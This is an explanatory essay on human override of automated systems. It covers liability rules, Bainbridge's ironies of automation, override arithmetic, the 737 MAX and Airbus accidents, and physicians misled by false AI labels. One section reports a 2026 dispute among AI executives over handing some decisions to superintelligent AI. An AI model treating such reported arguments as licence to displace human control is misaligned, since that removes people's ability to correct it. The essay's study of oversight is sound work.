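# Human override of automated systems: keeping professionals able to correct and improve them

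## Why experts should be able to overrule a machine

Human override is a person's decision to go against, stop or reverse the output of an automated system. A pilot overrides an autopilot by taking the controls. A doctor overrides prescribing software by ordering a combination of drugs that the software warned against. By the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers were writing about the difficulties of overriding the automated systems that ran chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Automated systems have since spread to work that depends on professional judgement, where an old question applies again. If the machine is usually right, why keep a trained person who can overrule it, and what does that person need to do it well?

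The first of four laws in the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that robotic systems and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them", as quoted by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman in his review *Humanizing Automation* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Pasquale gives his reasons briefly in *When medical robots fail* (Brookings), a commentary on medical malpractice. He argues that medical workers should in most cases be "helped, not replaced, by machines", because people are needed to override machines that err now and to help develop better ones later. Even if engineers one day build a fully autonomous robot surgeon, he argues, the ultimate backup would be a skilled human surgeon.

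Experts can also help develop better machines. In FUTURES Podcast's interview *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, Pasquale said that people who work close to patients or clients must help to find out whether a technology works at all, and must guide the public past the "snake oil". He described an online program for writing wills that seemed to assume that the will decides who inherits a certain large class of assets, when that actually depends on a separate form naming a beneficiary. When he pointed this out to people in legal technology, they thanked him for improving version 2.1. Professionals have reason to feel uneasy about making such corrections, since each one makes the software a better substitute for the person who supplied it. Pasquale responds that some legal questions have no clear answer for a program to absorb, and clients still need a guide for those.

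Shneiderman admired the book but wanted details as well as principles, including which agencies should act and with what deadlines and penalties. Pasquale has been quite specific on one matter, liability for harm.

### Software that warns and software that decides

His proposal separates complementary automation, in which a machine assists a professional who keeps the decision, from substitutive automation, in which the machine makes the decision instead. The example is the software doctors use to order prescriptions. One version warns the doctor that two pills may interact badly and lets the doctor decide what to do. Another version would "decide everything", stopping the doctor from prescribing the two pills together and giving the doctor no way to override it.

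Pasquale proposes the ordinary negligence standard for the software that warns. If a mistaken alert harmed a patient, the patient could sue both the doctor and the vendor, but to win against the vendor, the patient would have to prove that it had been careless, for instance by failing to keep the drug data up to date. The doctor might still bear most or all of the responsibility. Pasquale proposes strict liability for the software that decides, which means the maker and sellers may owe compensation for harm even if nobody was careless. If the patient needed both pills and was harmed by the block, the vendor would have to pay.

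Pasquale (2024), in *The Price of Autonomy*, gives several grounds for applying strict liability, rather than negligence, when a doctor cannot override a system. The doctor cannot fairly answer for what such a system does, so responsibility has to go to those who built and sold it. Medicine has also long required a competent professional to stand between technology and patient. Pasquale regards a product that cuts this person out as defective because it removes a check that might have caught the error. A negligence rule would also leave some patients without compensation. A diagnostic system may outperform unaided doctors on average and still fail a minority group that its training data barely covered, and the vendor can reply that the product met the standard of care. Strict liability would make the vendor pay these patients, which gives it a reason to get better data.

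Strict liability would also make replacing doctors more expensive than assisting them. Pasquale intends this to slow premature automation, though he would let legislators cap damages. Where a machine's record is clearly as good as existing care, he would have public funds pay the damages or subsidise insurance. Vendors could argue for lower damages by showing how their system performs against human practice, which would disclose figures they now keep as trade secrets.

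Ryan Abbott, another legal scholar, proposes the opposite. Once a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, he argues, only negligence should apply, because a harsher rule holds back a machine that reduces harm. Pasquale finds this more plausible for cars than for medicine, because he expects health workers to be far more valuable in guiding the technology over the long term than safety drivers are for self-driving cars. His reply depends almost entirely on the claim that doctors help improve the machines. If they did little of this in practice, Abbott's argument would be hard to resist in medicine too. Pasquale also limits his principle to "the short to medium term", and he accepts that strict liability may be too harsh for countries with too few doctors, where patients may get no care at all without the machine.

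Pasquale's scheme has a further weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Manufacturers may want a human in the loop (someone who must approve, or can change, the machine's output before it takes effect) partly to deflect liability. Courts have tended to hold responsible whoever operated a device, or merely could have taken control of it. A vendor could add an override button and so move its product from strict liability to negligence. It therefore matters a great deal whether the doctor can really use the button.

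### What automation leaves for people to do

Four decades earlier, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* why a person in that position might fail. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable and inefficient tries to replace the operator, but can automate only the tasks the designer knows how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of duties, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

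Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Because this skill fades without use, an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. The expert then has to take over when something is probably wrong with the process, so the job requires more skill than average.

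Taking over also requires knowledge. Operators can recall what they know about a plant efficiently only if they use it often, and they build up that knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was of little use without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. On manual plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine does not have that time and must decide with minimal information.

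Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone must still notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

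The hardest part of the argument is explaining how operators can check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. The computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, the operator has no clear grounds for rejecting the computer's answer.

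She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that quietly compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She saw no useful human role in failures that unfold within seconds. The response to these must be automatic, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

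The support for this argument is scattered, and some of it is thin. Bainbridge's example of professional pride comes from a single plant, where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, so it applies much better to a night watch in a control room than to a doctor who sees alerts all day. Bainbridge's point about practice applies more widely, because it assumes only that skills fade without use and that the machine has taken over the work that used them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the reasoning to safety engineering as a whole, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability even though its own training, procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt.

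### Complacency, bias and deskilling

Later researchers named several ways in which people with the power to override a machine may fail to use that power well. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

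A doctor who has used prescribing software for five years might stop looking up unfamiliar drug combinations because the alerts have always been right. This is complacency, and it is present even on days when the software makes no mistake. If the software then fails to flag a dangerous combination and she signs the order despite a plain warning in the patient's chart, she is showing automation bias, which can appear only when the software is wrong or gives no warning. If the system later goes down for an afternoon and she can't remember interactions she once knew by heart, that loss of knowledge is deskilling.

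Complacency, automation bias and deskilling have to be measured separately. An observer can detect complacency by counting how often people check the machine. To detect bias, experimenters have to give people wrong advice, as they have done with physicians. Deskilling can be measured by how well a professional does the task without the machine, as researchers have done in colonoscopy. The remedies also differ. Telling people to look harder may reduce complacency, but it does little for someone who no longer recognises what they see. Bainbridge's later generations have a different problem from deskilling, because they never learned the manual task.

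Complacency and bias are still closely related. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, explains both through attention. It finds complacency when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On this account, a busy person who stops checking a reliable machine is saving attention for other tasks, which may be sensible until the machine fails.

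### Human roles and levels of automation

How much these failures matter depends on the role a design leaves to the person. Engineers have long described such roles on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself and may inform the person afterwards. It always does so at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Pasquale's second kind of prescribing software belongs roughly at this level.

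*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drug alert is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two.

In practice people occupy four main roles:

- **Doing the task with advice.** The doctor who reads a drug alert and then prescribes is the standard case. She practises her skill every day, but the advice may sway her when it is wrong.
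- **Approving each output.** Pasquale describes an experimental robot that stitches intestine and completes more than 83% of the suturing by itself, while an operator selects among the plans it proposes or approves a new one. Nothing happens without the operator's consent, although consent can become a habit.
- **Watching and intervening.** Sedasys, a machine that adjusted a patient's sedation by itself, won approval from the American regulator in 2013 on condition that someone trained in general anaesthesia was immediately available. This is Bainbridge's operator, with all of the operator's troubles.
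- **Reviewing afterwards.** A senior radiologist audits last month's diagnoses, or a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over thousands of cases.

Reviewing a machine's errors afterwards comes too late to help the patient whose scan it misread, but much of the improvement Pasquale hopes for has to happen during that review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone retrains or redesigns the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. One person will seldom be able to do all three.

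Putting automation and human control on a single scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) objects to this and treats the two as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. For example, prescribing software can check every pair of drugs in every order and still leave the final decision to the doctor. This is harder when the process moves faster than a person can think, as in the failures within seconds that Bainbridge discusses.

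### The arithmetic of override

Whether the last word improves matters is partly a question of numbers. Suppose that a machine gives yes-or-no answers and that a person may reverse any of them. The machine errs at rate e. The person catches a share c of its errors, and also wrongly reverses a share f of its right answers; such a reversal is a false override. The errors that remain are the machine errors that the person missed and the right answers that the person spoiled:

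final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a person catches half of a machine's errors (c = 50%) and wrongly changes one in fifty of its right answers (f = 2%). If the machine errs in 10% of cases, the person lowers the error rate to 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%, a clear gain. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the person raises the error rate to 0.5% + 1.98%, or about 2.5%, which more than doubles the number of errors.

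| Machine's error rate | Error rate after override | Share of overrides that are right | Highest f at which override still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 74% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 57% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.05% |

(c = 50% throughout; f = 2% in the second and third columns.)

Override lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that more than half of the person's overrides must be right. With these values of c and f, override helps only when the machine's error rate is above about 3.8%. Below that, override adds errors even if the person is as skilled as before, because right answers so outnumber wrong ones that a small tendency to reverse right answers outweighs the corrections. People therefore need to override a better machine more selectively. And c is likely to fall as the machine improves, because people stop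 checking a machine that seldom errs. If c drops to 10% while the machine errs in 1% of cases, the final error rate rises to 2.9%.

The formula leaves out several things that count in a person's favour. It treats all errors as equally bad, but a needless override may waste a few minutes, while a missed one may lead to a death. At a 1% machine error rate, the person in the example still does more good than harm if each caught error averts at least four times the damage of a false override. The formula also treats all cases as alike. Suppose the machine's overall error rate is 1%, but one case in forty is of a recognisable type in which it errs 20% of the time. If the person intervenes only in those cases, with the same c and f as before, the overall rate falls to about 0.8%. Selective overriding means, roughly, knowing where the machine is weak and leaving it alone elsewhere. Finally, e is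 an average of past cases. Patients, equipment and software change, and a system that used to err in 1% of cases may begin to err in 10% before anyone has measured the change.

### The dispute of November 2026

A version of this arithmetic underlies a dispute among the heads of AI companies over whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that it had become common inside the AI company Anthropic to think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical,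 safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans decide worse.

Executives at Anthropic's rivals had been speaking against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry expects machines to take over because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

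Amodei responded to the Axios report the day it appeared, writing that "it's absurd to suggest that I do" believe in surrendering human free will and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. In the same post, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*); Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" that month, about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei said his view was mixed on particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from end to end. He wrote that more autonomy there is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", and that his rivals "repeat slogans" about human control "without actually doing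 anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

The executives agree, at least in public, that AI should not govern, but they leave open whether it should take over professionals' tasks. The argument from self-driving cars is good wherever human overrides would mostly be false, but a safety record alone can't show where that is the case, because it measures e and not c or f. Amodei also wants meaningful human supervision where AI systems build their successors, which is close to Pasquale's hope that experts will shape the next machine as well as correct the present one.

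### Six conditions for a useful override

A right to overrule a machine can exist on paper and nowhere else. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out, and they warn of an "illusion of human control" where people have the responsibility but no power to prevent harm. Put together with Bainbridge's operators and Pasquale's two purposes, this yields six conditions on which workplaces as different as a cockpit and a software team can be compared:

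1. The person notices the error, through an alarm, a display or his or her own observation.
2. The person has the skill to judge it, and can tell a machine's mistake from an answer that is merely surprising.
3. The person has time to work out what is happening and respond before the harm is done.
4. The person has a working means of stopping or changing the output.
5. The person has permission to act, from the employer and from the law, a matter that the EU's AI Act and American health-care bills now address.
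6. The correction reaches people who can change the system.

To catch a machine's error, a person must notice it and have the skill, time, means and permission to correct it. These five conditions together determine c, the share of machine errors that the person catches. If each condition is met in 90% of the cases where the previous ones are met, the person catches about 59% of the errors; if any one is never met, the person catches none. Skill is also needed to keep f low. Sending the correction to the developers doesn't help with the current case, but it can lower e, the machine's error rate, for everyone who uses the system afterwards.

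## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who could not stop the automation in time

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots were allowed to overrule the software, and they had two switches within reach that cut power to the motor it used. One crew never used the switches, and the other used them when the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The day before the first crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

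### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the handling. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing needed MCAS to pass certification and to make the MAX feel enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

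MCAS worked by changing the trim, which is the setting of the horizontal stabiliser. This small wing at the tail balances the aircraft in pitch, and if it is set wrongly, a pilot has to hold a constant force on the control column to stay level. Pilots normally adjust it with electric switches on the control wheel. MCAS also moved it, always nose-down at first, whenever a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

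A false high reading therefore started a loop:

1. MCAS trimmed the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at low speed.
2. The pilot pressed the trim switches, which stopped MCAS and reset it.
3. Five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down again if the sensor still read high.

A pilot could keep countering MCAS indefinitely by fully reversing each movement, but reversing only part of it left the aircraft further nose-down after each round. Two uncorrected rounds were enough to move the stabiliser to its limit. A partial correction could be worse than none, because using the trim switches reset MCAS. By KNKT's account, one way out was to stop using them altogether.

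On earlier 737s, a pilot could also interrupt nose-down electric trim by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active because MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. That left the two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. Moving either one cut power to the trim motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilot's electric trim. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

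### Lion Air 043: the crew that stopped the trim

On 28 October 2018 Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar, Bali, for Jakarta. Mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor that day, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling his control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. Another warning showed that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The captain compared the displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer.

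Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving without any input from the crew. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots memorise a procedure, and moved the switches to cutout. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach this step, and MCAS had activated 12 times. A few minutes later the captain turned the power back on. The trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

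KNKT credits part of this success to an engineer telling the captain about the replaced sensor before take-off. None of the pilots knew that MCAS existed, but they also had the advantage of a third pilot watching and a captain who was free to look around because he was not flying.

The captain did not pass on the correction. He reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light about control pressure, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Overnight, an engineer in Jakarta worked through the procedure for the altitude warning, flushed the air-data lines, ran a test and released the aircraft. The captain had also written in an electronic safety report that a trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30 the next morning, about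 two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

An alert warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would probably have led him to the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had discovered this earlier, decided it was not a safety problem, and scheduled the fix for a later software update.

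### Lion Air 610: twenty-one corrections and a handover

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous day's faults. The stick shaker started at lift-off, and within about 40 seconds the first officer had called out a take-off configuration warning, a brake warning, an airspeed disagreement and an altitude disagreement.

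When the crew retracted the flaps, about two minutes into the flight, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain pulled on the column in less than 2 seconds but used the trim switches only after MCAS had finished. The crew then extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, though nothing suggests they knew why the trimming had stopped. They retracted the flaps again at 23:25:27 Universal Time. Over the next five and a quarter minutes, KNKT's timeline records 21 MCAS activations, and the crew countered every one with nose-up trim.

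The captain was overriding the automation about four times a minute, but only by reversing its output, which did not stop it from acting again. The work took up his attention. Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the emergency checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was the wrong remedy. The captain had first asked for it at 23:21:37, and the first officer did not begin reading it until 23:25:17. The crew could not finish the checklist because one step required the aircraft to be stable and in trim. Air traffic control did not treat a "flight control problem" as an emergency and gave the crew eight changes of heading. The crew could have avoided most of these by declaring an emergency, but they never did.

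At 23:30:48, 66 seconds before the recorder stopped, the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that he had been trimming against something the whole time.

| Time | Stabiliser setting after MCAS acted (0 is fully nose-down) | Pull on the first officer's column |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
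| 23:31:43 | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

In these four activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, even for a brief two-handed pull. By then the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

Skill was one factor. The first officer's training records noted trouble with handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist, and KNKT thinks the captain had learned from training or experience to keep trimming, while the first officer had not. The crew had more than nine minutes from the first activation to the end of the flight, over twice as long as the previous crew had needed, but they had no way to see that the heavy column, the rattling and the conflicting dial readings had one cause. No manual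 or training course mentioned MCAS, because Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed. The reasoning was that MCAS ran automatically in the background and that crews would not normally encounter it.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the switches were not enough

Pilots knew more by the time of the second crash. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual describing how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. The addition included instructions for pilots to move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

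Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published that September by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the flight from preliminary findings. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. The stick shaker started, a general caution light came on, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides diverged. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 9 seconds, and the captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He reversed all of the second movement, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

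This was the right diagnosis, and it came far sooner than on Lion Air 043. The switches also worked. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the recorder shows four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabiliser movements. But the crew still had to pull hard to stay level, and they found that the hand wheel did not work. The usual explanation is that at high speed the air presses so hard on a badly set stabiliser that a person cannot turn the wheel.

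The cutout switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also disabled the electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two very short nose-up electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft dived. Turning the power back on went against the new instruction, but it was the only quick way left to raise the nose, and it might have worked if the pilots had held the trim switches long enough.

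Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 reported that the American and French investigators each took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The objection is partly fair, because the aircraft would have been much easier to fly if the pilots had pressed the trim switches for longer before using the cutout switches. But they had to do these two things in the right order while the control column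 was shaking, and their instructions stressed only one of them.

### The three-second pilot

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Its engineers assumed that a crew would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the controls, promptly trim away the extra force and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Following FAA guidance, they assumed the crew would respond within 3 seconds.

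The assumption was about right for the pilots' first pull on the column, which came within 2 to 3 seconds on both Lion Air flights. But they were reacting to a heavy column without knowing what had made it heavy. On flight 610, the captain took 8 seconds to use the trim switches when MCAS activated for the second time. The crew of flight 043 took almost four minutes to recognise a runaway stabiliser, and the crew of flight 610 never did. The failure did not look like the textbook case, in which the stabiliser keeps moving, because MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and then started again. The trim wheel turns audibly as the stabiliser moves, but KNKT thinks the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned it out.

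The tests behind the assumption were much less demanding than the accidents. To simulate a fault, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator and observed how pilots responded. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such a fault, so its test pilots did not face a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. The simulations also did not cover the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing had first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit after flight tests and judged by engineering analysis that the earlier results still held. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but decided that these were no worse than a single one because the pilot would trim each one away.

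On this basis Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating set how often the fault could be allowed to happen. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated, from a single failure in a young fleet, that an angle-of-attack sensor failed about once in a million hours. That rate was acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. A hazardous rating would generally have required Boeing to use two sensors.

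The safety assessment assumed that c, the share of the machine's errors that people catch in the override formula, was 100%. KNKT observes that the rules require a calculation of how likely equipment is to fail, but that this calculation excludes human error, even where the crew is the safeguard. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against all the alarms a fault would set off, and that regulators develop proper methods for doing so. It also wanted cockpit systems that tell a crew which of several alarms to deal with first. In 2002, an FAA study written with industry had pointed out that there were no good methods for predicting pilots' mistakes.

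### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can overcome with the column. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, operators also had to test the sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft returned to service.

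| Change | What it does | Condition for override it restores |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares two sensors | One bad sensor can no longer start it | None: it prevents the error |
| One activation per event | A partial correction no longer starts another round | Time |
| Limited authority | Pulling on the column is always enough to hold the nose up | A working means |
| Alert when the sensors disagree | Pilots and mechanics can see the cause | Noticing the error, and passing the correction on |
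| MCAS in manuals and training | Crews know what may be moving the trim | Skill to judge it |
| Sensor test before return to service | Finds a sensor like the one fitted in Denpasar | None: it prevents the error |

Limiting MCAS's authority probably helps the pilot most. It makes the assumption about reaction time much less important, because a crew that doesn't understand what is happening can still counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column, which every crew did within seconds. Comparing the sensors improves overall safety the most and works without the pilot. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, so when they disagree, MCAS stays off and the crew flies without it.

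### Limits that a pilot cannot push through

MCAS was unusual for Boeing, which has traditionally given pilots final authority. On its 777, for example, the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, such as its maximum bank angle, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed this soft limit. Modern Airbus airliners have hard limits. The pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and, in normal operation, block any command that would stall the aircraft, overstress it or bank it too far. This flight-envelope protection resembles the prescribing software in Pasquale's example that blocks a combination of drugs outright.

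On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one of the aircraft's three air-data units began to send out brief false values, and two minutes later the flight-control computers reacted to false spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, at first without effect. The aircraft then responded and he levelled off, but it pitched down a second time (ATSB, 2009). The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. At least 60 had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that injuries among them were more frequent and more severe.

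The captain noticed the error at once, judged it correctly and had the skill to fix it, but for a moment he had no way to do so. Comparing sensors, a safeguard Boeing later adopted for MCAS, had not prevented the fault. The A330 had three units, but a flaw in the algorithm still let repeated spikes from one of them through. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, though the investigators never found what triggered the spikes.

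Yet the record of these aircraft is also the best argument for hard limits. The ATSB's final report, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, says that this flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Even if a soft limit would have let the captain prevent the whole upset, it would have made the fleet safer only if pilots wrongly overrode a correct limit less than once in 28 million hours, assuming both mistakes are equally harmful. Wrongly overriding the limit is worse, since everyone on flight 72 survived and a stall can kill everyone on board. The figure covers only this fault, not every way the protection might fail, but MCAS still compares poorly, since the whole MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours when Lion Air 610 crashed.

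Hard limits also help pilots who have no time to be careful. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back and get the steepest climb the wing allows. On an aircraft without such limits, they must also avoid pulling too hard.

But the protection may shut off when the data it depends on fail. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and so did the stall protection, which would have prevented the crew from stalling the aircraft. The pilots, out of practice at flying by hand at that height, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea with 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the stream of failure messages had not helped the pilots work out what was wrong, and the NTSB saw the same difficulty in the two MAX crashes.

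## Physicians given wrong advice by AI

The pilots of the 737 MAX knew that something was wrong with their aircraft but could not stop it in time. A physician who gets wrong advice from an AI system, by contrast, can reject it without physical effort and usually has minutes to think, but wrong advice looks the same as right advice. Overriding it therefore depends mostly on noticing the error and having the skill to judge it. Researchers test this by giving physicians advice that the researchers know is wrong.

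### Labels that outweighed the patients' results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would abandon a false AI classification once their own patients' results contradicted it. They recruited people on the survey platform Prolific who said they were working doctors, and analysed the answers of 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The instructions said an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For every patient, the participant saw the classification, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

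The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Participants followed the labels in both experiments, and the labels also influenced their final judgments of how effective the drug was.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug (0 to 100) | Correct rating |
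|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The gaps between the labels are roughly 0.7 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In the first experiment, the average participant withheld a good drug from 13 of the 30 patients with the low label, and six or seven of those 13 stayed ill as a result.

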